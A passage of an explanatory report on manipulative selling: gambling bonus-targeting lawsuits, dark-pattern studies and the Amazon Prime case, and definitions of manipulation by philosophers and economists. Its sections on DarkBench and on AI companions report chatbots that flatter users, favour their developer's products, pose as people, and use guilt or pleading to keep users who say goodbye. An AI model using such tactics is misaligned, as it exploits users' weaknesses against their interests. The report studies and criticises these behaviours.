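The Court of Appeal said the case must return to the High Court but left open which issues would go back. On 28 September, however, the UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on some of his grounds, according to its case page for *Hestview Limited and another v RTM* (2026). In his proposed appeal, he raises the question of whether consent has a subjective element and challenges the Court of Appeal's procedure. The objective test stands until the Supreme Court rules.

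### When should a betting company know?

Gamblers who sued on other grounds have already failed the "should have known" test. Lee Gibson lost £1,480,728.84 on Betfair's betting exchange between 2009 and 2019, Park reports in *Court dismisses appeal against Betfair*. Psychiatrists for both sides agreed that Gibson had a gambling disorder, but the Court of Appeal rejected his claim in December 2025 because Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about the disorder, according to the law firm Bird & Bird.

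The High Court took a similarly narrow view in November 2026, when it dismissed a negligence claim by the family of Luke Ashton, who died by suicide in 2021. The family had alleged that Betfair encouraged Ashton to bet and so worsened a gambling disorder (Claims Journal, *UK's Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers*, 2026). According to *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators' duty of care* (Andrews, 2026), an account from the chambers that represented Betfair's operator, a duty would probably arise only if the company had notice of a diagnosis or of behaviour extreme enough to show a total lack of control. The evidence did not establish that Ashton had a disorder. The judge also declined to turn the regulator's broader rules into a duty to individual customers.

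This standard concerns psychiatric injury, and "fairness" in data law could turn out to be stricter, but both face the same difficulty. A model that predicts who will respond to a bonus may pick up signs of addiction without anyone labelling them as such. If liability depends only on what a company actually knew, the company has a reason not to look for those signs. A test based on what it should have known weakens that incentive, but only if courts expect a company to examine its customers' data for harm as carefully as it does for sales.

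### Lawsuits and bills in the United States

American plaintiffs have challenged the targeting more directly. In April 2025 the city of Baltimore sued DraftKings and FanDuel, the two largest US sports betting companies, under its consumer protection ordinance. The city alleges that the companies use customers' data to identify people with gambling problems, then use bonuses, personalized messages and VIP treatment to press them to keep betting. The city does not have to prove that either company owed an individual gambler a duty of care, which was the obstacle in the British cases.

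Individual gamblers have struggled in US courts as well. In 2024 a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a suit by Sam Antar, who said BetMGM's staff had kept sending him bonuses while he gambled compulsively.

The SAFE Bet Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would stop sports betting companies from using AI to track individuals' gambling, tailor offers to them or create "microbets", which are bets on events as small as the next pitch. This would rule out system D without anyone having to prove why a customer was about to stop. But a ban on tracking needs an exception for safety, because companies use the same records to find people at risk.

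### Using the same data to protect people

Typical warning signs of a gambling problem include rapid deposits, play late at night, larger bets after losses and cancelled withdrawals. Companies often train detection models on customers who *self-excluded*, meaning they asked the company to bar them. Self-exclusion is a clear event to predict, but a model trained on it may miss people who have not yet admitted to a problem.

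Even a good model for detecting gambling disorder flags many customers wrongly, because most customers don't have the disorder. Suppose 300 of 10,000 customers do, and a model catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. It flags 240 people correctly and 970 wrongly, so about one in five flags is right. Closing all 1,210 accounts would be hard to justify, but withholding bonuses from everyone flagged would do very little harm to the 970 flagged wrongly.

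What happens after a flag matters at least as much as the flag's accuracy. Michael Auer and Mark Griffiths (2015) studied 1.6 million online slot sessions in which a pop-up appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. A plain message led 0.67% of players to stop. A version that told players how unusual their play was and corrected common mistaken beliefs roughly doubled that to 1.39%, but almost everyone still kept playing.

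Personal contact has worked better. In *Reaching out to big losers* (2019), Jakob Jonsson and colleagues worked with Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, to randomly assign some of its highest-spending customers to a phone call, a letter or no contact. Both the call and the letter included how much the customer had lost. Over the next 12 weeks, expected losses fell by 29% in the phone group, 15% in the letter group and 3% in the no-contact group.

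A bookmaker loses a lot of revenue if its best customers' losses fall by 29%. SBG already had a mechanism to suppress marketing, but it failed RTM because of where the company had set the thresholds. A regulator can check those thresholds, or require a risk flag to block a bonus before the marketing software sends it. Compulsory spending limits and affordability checks would go further, since they don't depend on a company's model detecting a problem first.

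## What do dark patterns do to people's choices?

*Dark patterns*, a term designers have used since 2010, are interface designs that get people to do what they would not choose if the screen set out the options plainly. For example, a subscription company can sometimes keep a customer just by making the cancel button hard to find. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps.

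### How the patterns work

| Pattern | Example | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding information | A fee that appears only at checkout | The person compares the wrong prices |
| Adding effort | Six clicks to cancel what took one click to join | The person gives up or puts it off |
| Creating false urgency | A countdown that restarts when it reaches zero | The person decides before looking elsewhere |
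| Setting defaults | A ticked box for insurance | The person agrees by doing nothing |
| Repeated asking | An upgrade prompt that returns after each refusal | The person has to refuse every time, but accept only once |

Most of these have honest relatives. Some deadlines are real, a good default saves time, and a confirmation page can prevent an accidental cancellation.

Repeated asking works largely because each prompt is another chance for the person to agree. If each prompt has a 5% chance of success, 20 prompts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The true figure would be lower, because people who have refused several times are more likely to refuse again.

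Adding effort works especially well on people with present bias. Suppose a subscriber with the jacket shopper's β of 0.7 wants to leave a service that costs $15 a month, or about 50 cents a day. Cancelling today takes *h* dollars' worth of effort now. Cancelling tomorrow takes the same effort and wastes another 50 cents, but the subscriber gives both of those future costs a weight of only 0.7. The subscriber therefore cancels today only if

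*h < 0.7 × (h + 0.50)*

which means that *h* has to be below about $1.17. If the effort is greater than that, a naive subscriber plans to cancel tomorrow, makes the same comparison the next day, and may go on paying for months. Someone with no present bias would cancel at once, since waiting saves no effort. A company can therefore keep some customers with a fairly small nuisance.

### Mild and aggressive versions of the same offer

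Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested how much dark patterns change people's decisions. They told nearly 2,000 American adults, who thought they were taking a survey about privacy, that they would receive an identity-theft protection plan that was free at first and then had a monthly fee. The researchers varied how hard it was to refuse the plan.

| Version | How people could refuse | Accepted the plan |
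|---|---|---|
| Control | Click "decline" | 11.3% |
| Mild | Choose "other options" over a recommended "accept" button, then reject the plan in loaded wording | 25.8% |
| Aggressive | The same, then sit through several screens of information and answer a confusing question | 41.9% |

Less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns. People accepted a plan at $8.99 a month about as readily as one at $2.99.

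The aggressive version made people noticeably angrier, and more of them abandoned the survey. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without a comparable rise in anger or abandonment.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual patterns. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing worked best. Loaded wording and claims about what other people had chosen worked moderately well. Messages urging people to act now had no detectable effect, though urgency may matter more for something people already want, such as a concert ticket, than for a plan they hadn't asked for.

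These results suggest that mild dark patterns may do more harm in total than aggressive ones if they reach enough people. For every 1,000 people, the mild version added 145 sign-ups and the aggressive one added 306, so the mild version would add more overall if a little over twice as many people encountered it.

Companies have a reason to prefer mild dark patterns to aggressive ones. Suppose that each sign-up earns a company $20 and each customer who leaves in anger costs it $100. For every 1,000 customers, the aggressive version brings in 161 more sign-ups than the mild one, worth $3,220. If it also drives away more than 32 extra customers, the mild version is more profitable. Customers who aren't angry are also less likely to complain to a regulator. The experiment measured how people respond to each version, not how often companies use it.

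### A fee that appears late

The ticket resale site StubHub ran a much larger test with real money, described in *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020). In August 2015, StubHub randomly divided several million US visitors into two groups. One group saw prices that included all fees from the start. The other saw only the sellers' prices until checkout, where StubHub added a fee of about 15%.

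Over ten days, visitors who saw the fee late spent about 21% more on average than those who saw the full price from the start. They were 14.1% more likely to buy a ticket, and those who bought spent 5.4% more, partly because they chose better seats. Many changed their minds at checkout, where only 18.5% of those who reached the final page completed the purchase, compared with 33.4% of those who had seen the full price from the start. But so many more people reached that page that total purchases still rose.

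A buyer with $100 to spend might pick a ticket listed at $100 and then discover that it costs $115 with the fee. The sensible response is to go back and look for one listed at $87. Visitors who were shown the fee late did go back more often, but some evidently paid the higher price. Experience helped only a little, since showing the fee late still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times.

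As with Luguri and Strahilevitz's mild version, buyers showed no sign of a backlash. Those who had seen the fee late were 3.3% less likely to have stopped using StubHub a year later. Blake and colleagues caution that a purchase also teaches people that the site is reliable, which could hide any resentment about the fee.

Revealing fees late doesn't always raise sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of a German cinema that revealed its surcharge for 3D films only at checkout. More people started to buy tickets, but more dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out. More StubHub customers went ahead, perhaps because reconsidering meant comparing many seats again, whereas a cinema customer has usually chosen a film and needs only to decide whether it is worth the price.

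After the experiment, StubHub began showing fees late in the purchase across its whole site. In April 2026 it agreed to refund $10 million to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, that it had advertised tickets without their full price. The FTC's contribution to the OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) describes the case, which concerned sales in May 2025.

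### Amazon Prime: a practice the law caught

The FTC's best-known dark pattern case concerned Prime, Amazon's subscription for faster delivery and other services. The agency sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people without their consent and deliberately made it hard for them to cancel.

According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), Amazon shoppers who were not Prime members had to pass a page offering Prime on their way to checkout. A large orange button, which read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" in one version, enrolled them, while a much less prominent link let them decline. An internal Amazon document called this tactic "misdirection".

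Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks. Cancelling online took six clicks across four pages, with fifteen options along the way. Amazon named this process "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. Customer service staff could cancel a membership themselves, but company policy was to send callers to the online process.

The FTC sued under two laws. The FTC Act broadly bans unfair or deceptive practices. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act covers online sales in which a company treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges, and it requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop the charges. Under the second law, the FTC could challenge the cancellation process for not being simple, without having to show what each subscriber had been thinking.

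In a draft internal memo from late 2020, Amazon designers and researchers described company techniques as "designed to mislead or trick users". The FTC alleged in its complaint that managers had known since at least 2018 that people were joining by accident, and that in December 2020 executives reversed changes that would have prevented some of these sign-ups. A clearer enrolment page was rejected in one memo because it would cause a "shock" to business performance. When it announced the settlement, the FTC quoted other internal documents describing unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

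Amazon judged the Prime division by its number of subscribers. The FTC alleged that one executive told staff not to fix accidental enrolment unless they could do so without reducing that number. An AI system optimized to maximize subscriber numbers would also leave accidental enrolment in place if fixing it reduced them.

Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to documents obtained by the news site Insider. Some people may have stayed because the extra pages reminded them of benefits they valued, so the figure does not measure how many wanted to cancel but gave up.

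Amazon settled in September 2025, days after the trial began. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million people, or about $43 each if shared equally. That is just under the price of three months of Prime at $14.99 a month. The whole settlement equalled about a tenth of Prime's annual subscription revenue, as stated in the FTC's complaint.

Amazon must now show a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms, and let people cancel by the same method they used to join. It admitted no wrongdoing. Amazon said it had already made these changes, in some cases years earlier, according to Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025).

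### Patterns that nobody designed

Amazon employees devised the Iliad cancellation pages and argued about them in writing. Software that tests designs automatically can arrive at a similar process without anyone devising or debating it. If a cancellation process has ten features with two versions each, such as button order or whether to include a page of benefits, there are 1,024 possible designs, and a bandit algorithm can settle on the one that keeps the most subscribers.

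System E, the subscription with tuned cancellation steps, might compare the two designs below, each shown to 1,000 people who want to cancel. The numbers are invented.

| | Short process | Long process |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | 900 | 760 |
| Accept a discount and stay | 100 | 100 |
| Give up partway | 0 | 140 |
| Share retained, as the software records it | 10% | 24% |

The software selects the long process because that process keeps more subscribers. It counts the 140 people who gave up on cancelling the same as the 100 who accepted a better deal. StubHub's experiment had the same limitation, since the higher revenue from showing fees late did not reveal whether buyers were happy with better seats or had misjudged the price.

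A company could tell the groups apart by checking whether people who abandoned a cancellation used the service afterwards or soon tried to cancel again, or by asking them. In 2019, Amazon surveyed people who had cancelled Prime and learned that some had never meant to join.

Automated testing also changes what an investigator can find. There may be no memo about misdirection, only a list of designs and their retention rates. Those records could still help by showing how many more people failed to cancel under each design. Amazon's memos are better evidence of what its managers knew.

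### Pressure in conversation

Investigators can photograph a cancellation page, but a chatbot may word its reply differently for every customer, so evidence of pressure may appear only in the transcripts.

Kran and colleagues made an early attempt to measure it. Their DarkBench test put 660 prompts to 14 language models from 2024 or earlier, and three other models judged the 9,240 replies. They looked for six behaviours:

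- favouring the developer's own products
- fostering a false sense of friendship to keep the user
- flattering the user's beliefs
- posing as a person
- changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rewording it
- producing harmful content

On average, 48% of replies showed the behaviour the prompt tested for. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Harmful content, one of the behaviours tested, is more a safety problem than a dark pattern, but excluding it lowers the average only to about 47%.

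The researchers wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the models would show them less often in ordinary use. Only one of the behaviours, favouring the developer's products, resembles selling. Its rate averaged 29% and ranged from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. The later flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues are a better guide to what models do when a company gives them something to sell.

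### Chatbots that respond to a goodbye

AI companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or in-app purchases. Users sometimes say goodbye before they leave, so the software can detect that they are about to go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and more often in longer conversations.

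To see how popular apps respond to a user's goodbye, the researchers had a language model play the user, exchanging four messages with a companion before saying goodbye. They repeated this 200 times on each of six apps, and two of them classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, pressure or some other emotional tactic to keep the user talking. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app that sold no premium extras, produced none.

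These rates don't show that the companies planned the tactics. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a possessive reply may reflect the character's written personality. The replies could also come from training that rewarded longer conversations, or from fiction in a model's training data. An outside audit can't separate these causes.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work in an experiment with 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye. The software replied with one of six messages, and the person could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

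| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user had not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

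The paper's headline result, that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages, while the longest extra stay was about six times the control group's. The final message in the table made people curious, and the more forceful ones often made them angry enough to argue. Greater enjoyment was not the reason they stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, 75.4% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely.

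In another experiment, 1,137 people read these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 74 after the arm-grabbing message and 70 after the plea to stay. The average after the promise of "one more thing" was 43, not significantly different from the neutral farewell, even though people recognized that message as more manipulative than the farewell.

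In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, aggressive tactics increased sign-ups but also angered people, so a company had to weigh one against the other. Among the farewell messages, however, the most effective was also one of the least resented. Software that tested farewells to keep people talking would probably choose that message, and penalising the software for lost customers would not change its choice.

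The extra 82 seconds of conversation cost participants no money, and the researchers did not measure spending. Participants were paid to talk to a chatbot they had just started using. A subscription company that handles cancellations by chat could still use the same hook to introduce a discount or another month's trial. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare, across a large sample of transcripts, what the chatbot wrote when people tried to leave with what it wrote the rest of the time.

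## Where do philosophers and economists draw the line between persuasion and manipulation?

People who read the companion apps' replies could tell that "one more thing" was manipulative, but it still kept users talking longer than any other message. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. If it does, a clear enough label makes a manipulative sales pitch legitimate.

### Influence that people don't notice

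Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. It usually works by exploiting a weakness such as a bias or a low mood. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, are open. Persuasion offers reasons or incentives that a person can weigh and turn down. Coercion leaves only one acceptable option, but the person knows why they are taking it, as when someone hands over a wallet at gunpoint.

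Susser and colleagues illustrate the definition with two stories about a person who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of the person, who gives in. In the second, friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where the person will see them, and the person decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues count only the second as manipulation, even though it leads to the better decision, because the person in the first story knew what the friends were doing and could allow for it.

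The definition works best on cases like one that an Australian newspaper reported in 2017. According to the newspaper, a leaked Facebook document described how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 at moments when they felt insecure. Facebook denied offering such targeting. A teenager who saw an ad chosen this way would not have known why it appeared at that moment.

An influence can count as open even if people don't fully understand it. Most smokers can guess roughly why a cigarette packet carries a frightening photograph. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the photographs to turn smokers into drinkers, because an assumption that people can normally rely on would then be false. A shopper who assumes that a shopping assistant is impartial is in a similar position. The definition is still used in AI research, where *DISARM-ing the Hidden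 Puppetmaster* (2026) describes AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective.

Some manipulation seems obvious to its target, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, uses the example of an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink to beat them to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that the alcoholic either could not resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. Neither description fits well, because nobody forced the alcoholic to drink, and "a bad reason" leaves out that the employee used a known weakness.

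### Influence that spoils a decision

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2015) does not treat secrecy as a requirement for manipulation. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In one example, US banks responded to a new Federal Reserve rule by urging customers to opt in to expensive overdraft programmes with messages such as "STAY PROTECTED". The wording made costly credit sound like a safeguard that customers were about to lose.

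Sunstein includes the word "sufficiently" so that the definition doesn't cover a friend who recommends something in a cheerful voice. But someone then has to decide how much reflection is enough for a T-shirt and how much for a mortgage. Susser and colleagues object that this builds a value judgement into the definition. If police are justified in tricking a kidnapper, they argue, then the police have engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as they needed to, and the trick no longer counts as manipulation. In Sunstein's paper, however, "sufficiently" concerns how much a person reflects, not whether the influence is justified.

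Klenk objects that people often have good reasons for responses that involve no reflection, and this objection is harder to answer. A hungry passer-by may follow the smell of fresh bread into a bakery without deliberating, and few people would call the baker a manipulator.

Robert Noggle's 1996 account, which Susser and colleagues summarize, starts from ideals for a person's state of mind. Ideally, people's beliefs are true, they want things they have reason to want, and their emotions suit the situation. Manipulating someone means trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions away from the ideal as the influencer sees it. A clear case is a salesperson who stokes a customer's fear of burglary beyond what the salesperson thinks the risk deserves. The account also explains why only some guilt trips are manipulative, since a person may really have something to feel guilty about.

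Because the ideals are the influencer's own, a salesperson who sincerely shares the customer's fear can use the same words without manipulating anyone. That seems right for an honest mistake, but it also excuses sellers who have convinced themselves of their own pitch. The philosopher Anne Barnhill therefore uses objective ideals and adds that manipulation typically works against the target's interests. Sunstein responds that people can be manipulated into buying a car they end up enjoying. Susser and colleagues object to Noggle's account with the second martini story, in which the secret campaign brought the drinker closer to the ideals. In his recent book *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation more simply as influence that works by introducing a mistake into someone's mental states or processes.

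### Not caring whether people see the reasons

Klenk argues that a person manipulates by trying to get someone to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the method reveals any reasons for it. His example is a meditation app that sends reminders. The same reminder to the same user may be manipulative or not, depending on why the designers chose it. It is not manipulative if they chose it because it shows users why they might want to meditate, but it is if they would have sent it anyway to increase use of the app.

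This definition covers the colleague with the drinks, and it doesn't depend on how alert the target is. Klenk thinks the hidden-influence view is wrong to make alertness matter. Suppose a car salesperson flatters a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. If manipulation has to be hidden, the flattery doesn't count as manipulation because the buyer noticed it, and people who don't notice such tactics seem partly to blame for being manipulated.

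The drawback of Klenk's definition is its breadth. It covers parents who steer small children without explaining themselves, and Klenk accepts that it also covers "very many" economic transactions. Klenk replies that manipulation is not always wrong. That is consistent, but it means that calling a sales system manipulative does not settle whether anyone should object to it.

### True information in the wrong order

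Sellers may be able to manipulate even customers who think clearly and know what the seller is doing. In *Manipulation By Mislaid Priorities*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) define manipulation as prioritizing information in a way that conflicts with its recipients' interests. Shoppers don't have time to read everything about a product, so they read what the seller makes easiest to find.

Whether this hurts shoppers depends on how a product's features combine. A bad wireless connection or very expensive ink is enough to make a printer a poor buy, but a theme park can be a great day out even if some of the rides are dull. As an invented example, suppose each product costs $60 and has two features, each with a 50% chance of being good. The shopper has time to check only one, and knows how the seller or the law decides which comes first. The table shows the shopper's average gain.

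| Product | Seller puts a good feature first | Both equally prominent | Law puts a bad feature first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printer: worth $200 if both features are good, otherwise nothing | $5 | $20 | $35 |
| Theme park: worth $200 if either feature is good, otherwise nothing | $105 | $90 | $90 |

If the seller can put a good feature first, the printer buyer sees a good feature whenever the printer has one. The other feature is also good in only a third of those cases, so the printer is worth about $67 on average, just enough to justify buying it. The buyer has made no error and knows what the seller is doing, but two out of three purchases are useless. At a price of $70, the same buyer would sensibly refuse every printer, including the good ones.

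A compulsory warning solves the printer problem but makes the theme park's customers worse off, because it uses up their attention on a dull ride when they needed to hear about a good one. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar admit it would be awkward to call such a warning manipulation, although it causes the same type of harm. Their definition is therefore more useful for identifying a certain kind of loss than for assigning blame.

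### The five systems under each definition

The next table applies each definition to the five example systems. It assumes that the company tunes its software only to raise sales, loans, bets or subscriptions, and knows what the software has learned to do.

| What makes influence manipulative | A: discount reminder | B: sponsored assistant | C: loan when the account runs short | D: bonus when the customer may stop | E: long cancellation |
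|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is hidden | No, if the reason for the message is obvious | Yes, if the shopper thinks the assistant is impartial | Yes, if the borrower can't tell why it came now | Yes, if the bettor can't tell why it came now | Doubtful, since people can see the obstacles |
| It engages reflection too little | No | Yes, if it unfairly talks down the alternatives | Yes, if it rushes the decision | Probably, since it invites a quick bet | Yes, since it wears down a decision already made |
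| It departs from the influencer's own ideals | No | Yes, if the company thinks the cheaper item is as good | Yes, if the lender thinks the person should refuse | Yes, if the company thinks the person should stop | Doubtful, since tired people may give up without changing their minds |
| It is careless about revealing reasons | Yes, if the company would send it whether or not it was useful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
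| It puts the wrong information first | No, unless it obscures a larger cost | Yes, if praise crowds out drawbacks | Yes, if speed comes before cost | Yes, if the bonus comes before its conditions | Only if it buries the way to cancel |

Only Klenk's definition is likely to cover A, the reminder that looked legitimate. E fits three of the five definitions badly, although it looked like the clearest wrong. A subscriber who gives up on the fourth page may know exactly what the company is doing and still want to leave. This isn't coercion either, because the subscriber can still leave. Some philosophers treat manipulation as a form of pressure, like nagging, and their accounts fit E better. In his more recent work, Sunstein uses a separate term, "sludge", for making an action needlessly difficult in order to discourage it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

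For B, C and D, most of the answers depend on details such as what the person knows and how the offer presents its costs, so the prediction behind the offer does not settle them by itself.

### When people know, and it works anyway

In the e-book experiment, more than half of shoppers chose a sponsored title from the persuasive chatbot even when they saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels. A defender of the hidden-influence view can say that the labels revealed too little, because shoppers learned who was paying but not that the chatbot was attaching caveats to the other books. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about a manager who bluffs about being able to fire people. The staff know the manager is influencing them but are wrong about how.

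That reply needs a limit, since no shopper will know everything about how a chatbot works. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe that people may not know how a system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or that it is operating at all, and that it's unclear which kind of ignorance matters. Klenk describes a target who knows nearly everything. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows exactly why they appear and tries to ignore them, but she starts to have doubts about not having children.

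Klenk thinks the ads manipulate Zaire. Others may feel that the ads only raised a question she had reason to consider. If so, the ads should be judged by whether they helped her think about that question, which is closer to Sunstein's test than to a test of secrecy or of the advertiser's state of mind.

### When nobody meant it

The retailer's late-night discount raises the opposite problem because no one at the company intended to exploit people who were short of money. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulators must intend their influence to be hidden, and Sunstein also says that manipulation must be intentional. Noggle's 1996 account requires the influencer to have views about what people should believe and want, and a bandit algorithm has no such views.

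Klenk's definition is easier to apply here. The retailer aimed to sell and did not care whether its method showed customers a reason to buy, which is all the definition requires. Klenk also suggested that most AI systems cannot grasp what a reason is. That argument is weaker now that language models can set out a shopper's reasons for and against a purchase very well. But a company that trains a model solely on sales will keep a good explanation only if it increases sales.

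As a partial solution, Susser and colleagues recommend that investigators look for *manipulative practices*, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Investigators would then not have to prove what went on in each customer's mind. This approach might also cover a retailer that lets software choose what time to send a message and never checks who receives it.

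Carroll and colleagues write about AI systems that learn to manipulate without their designers intending it. They describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation differ (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but don't offer a single definition.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward during training. For example, it has an incentive to offer the late-night discount because the discount brings in more sales. The system may still not act on an incentive, because it may never learn the tactic. The period over which the reward accumulates also matters. A system can't get someone addicted with one message, but it could do so gradually if it learns from months of spending.

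*Intent* is meant to distinguish a consistent pattern from an accident, such as a harmful message that a bandit algorithm tries once and abandons. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that this does not imply the system is conscious or excuse its designers. One of them, Hal Ashton, has proposed stricter criteria, which require that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause that result, and benefits from it. On those criteria, the retailer's software might intend a sale but could not intend an overdraft, because it has no record of overdrafts. A company could therefore prevent its software from meeting the criteria for harmful intent by giving it less data about harm.

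*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable measure, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself can prompt them to say they noticed something. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which uses the same framework, calls covertness a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

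Assessing *harm* requires comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. For the late-night customer, the alternative could be the same discount at noon, no discount, or a rival's discount at midnight, and each comparison could give a different answer. Deciding which changes count as harmful also involves values. For example, a program that orders maths exercises to improve learning has to change what students believe in order to work.

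### Three complaints in one word

People who call a sales system manipulative may be objecting to how it treats customers, to the losses it causes, or to the seller's profit from those losses. Evidence for one of these complaints may do little to support the others.

Susser and colleagues consider the first the most serious. People want to make their own choices, even when someone else could choose better, and hidden influence takes some of that control away. On this view, the secretly sober drinker has a grievance despite losing nothing.

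The second complaint is that manipulation tends to leave people worse off. *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) sets out both complaints, and the earlier paper explains the reasoning behind this one. Borrowing from John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, Sunstein argues that outsiders usually know less than the chooser about the chooser's situation and tastes. A spending optimizer weakens that argument, because it may forecast a customer's bank balance better than the customer can. But Sunstein also asks why anyone who had the chooser's interests at heart wouldn't simply inform them. A lender that foresees a shortfall, for example, could send a warning about the balance without offering a loan. Whether the customer ends up worse off can also depend on whether the preferences that count are those they had when planning or when buying.

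On the third complaint, Posner's *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation* treats manipulation as an indirect form of fraud. The manipulator notices someone's wrong assumption and leaves it uncorrected, or expects them to draw a wrong conclusion and takes advantage of it. Value then passes from the victim to the manipulator. Sunstein similarly compares some manipulators to thieves.

A seller's gain is grounds for complaint when it comes from the customer's loss, but not by itself, because sellers gain from honest sales too. The credit card customer who paid $100 for a card worth $60 lost $40, even though every term was truthful. A reader whom a chatbot steered to an equally good novel lost nothing, but could still object to the method. The theme park's compulsory warning causes a loss but gives no one a motive to cause it.

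The remedies also differ. A refund makes up for a loss but doesn't change how a company treats its customers. An honest label may satisfy someone who objects to secrecy but still leave them with a loan they can't repay.

### The case for ordinary advertising

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained in 1958 that advertising manipulated consumers' desires, and philosophers including Tom Beauchamp and Roger Crisp made similar arguments in the 1980s. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Arrington argued in 1982 that advertising very seldom manipulates people, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence in 1997 that critics greatly overestimate advertising's power.

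The sceptics can point out that emotional appeals are common and often harmless. Sunstein describes a scene from the television series *Mad Men* in which an advertising executive sells a slide projector as a way back to childhood. The pitch includes no information about the projector's bulb or price, yet few people would want the law to forbid it. Emotional appeals can also benefit people. Carroll and colleagues mention graphic films about texting while driving, which may contain no new information but aren't clearly manipulative.

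Many customers also stand by what they bought. Most of the e-book readers who had kept their book still kept it after the researchers explained the sponsorship. A pitch can sometimes make customers like a product as well as choose it, so a critic may discount their later approval. But a critic who always does so no longer treats customers' opinions as evidence, which is odd for someone defending customers' right to decide for themselves.

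A broad definition also creates practical problems. If most salesmanship is manipulation, the word doesn't help a regulator choose which cases to pursue. Sunstein thinks that policing manipulation in general would cost far more than it was worth, and that the objection to manipulation is strongest when the manipulator is self-interested and succeeds in getting around people's reflection. Almost every seller is self-interested, so the second condition is the main way to tell cases apart. Sunstein (2025), in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, supports a moral right against manipulation but warns that a legal right could be vague and too broad. He proposes starting with a ban on the most egregious practices. Susser and colleagues are less willing to accept current advertising, and argue that having long tolerated manipulative advertising is no reason to continue.

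Some of the sceptics' points apply less well to spending optimizers. Phillips was writing before a shop could hold a separate conversation with each customer. Sunstein's tolerance of advertising depends on people recognizing it as advertising, but shoppers may mistake a chatbot for an adviser. The slide projector campaign would have shown everyone the same pictures, whereas system D offers a bonus to an individual bettor just when that person seems about to stop. Someone could accept the defence of the projector campaign and still object to the timing of the bonus.

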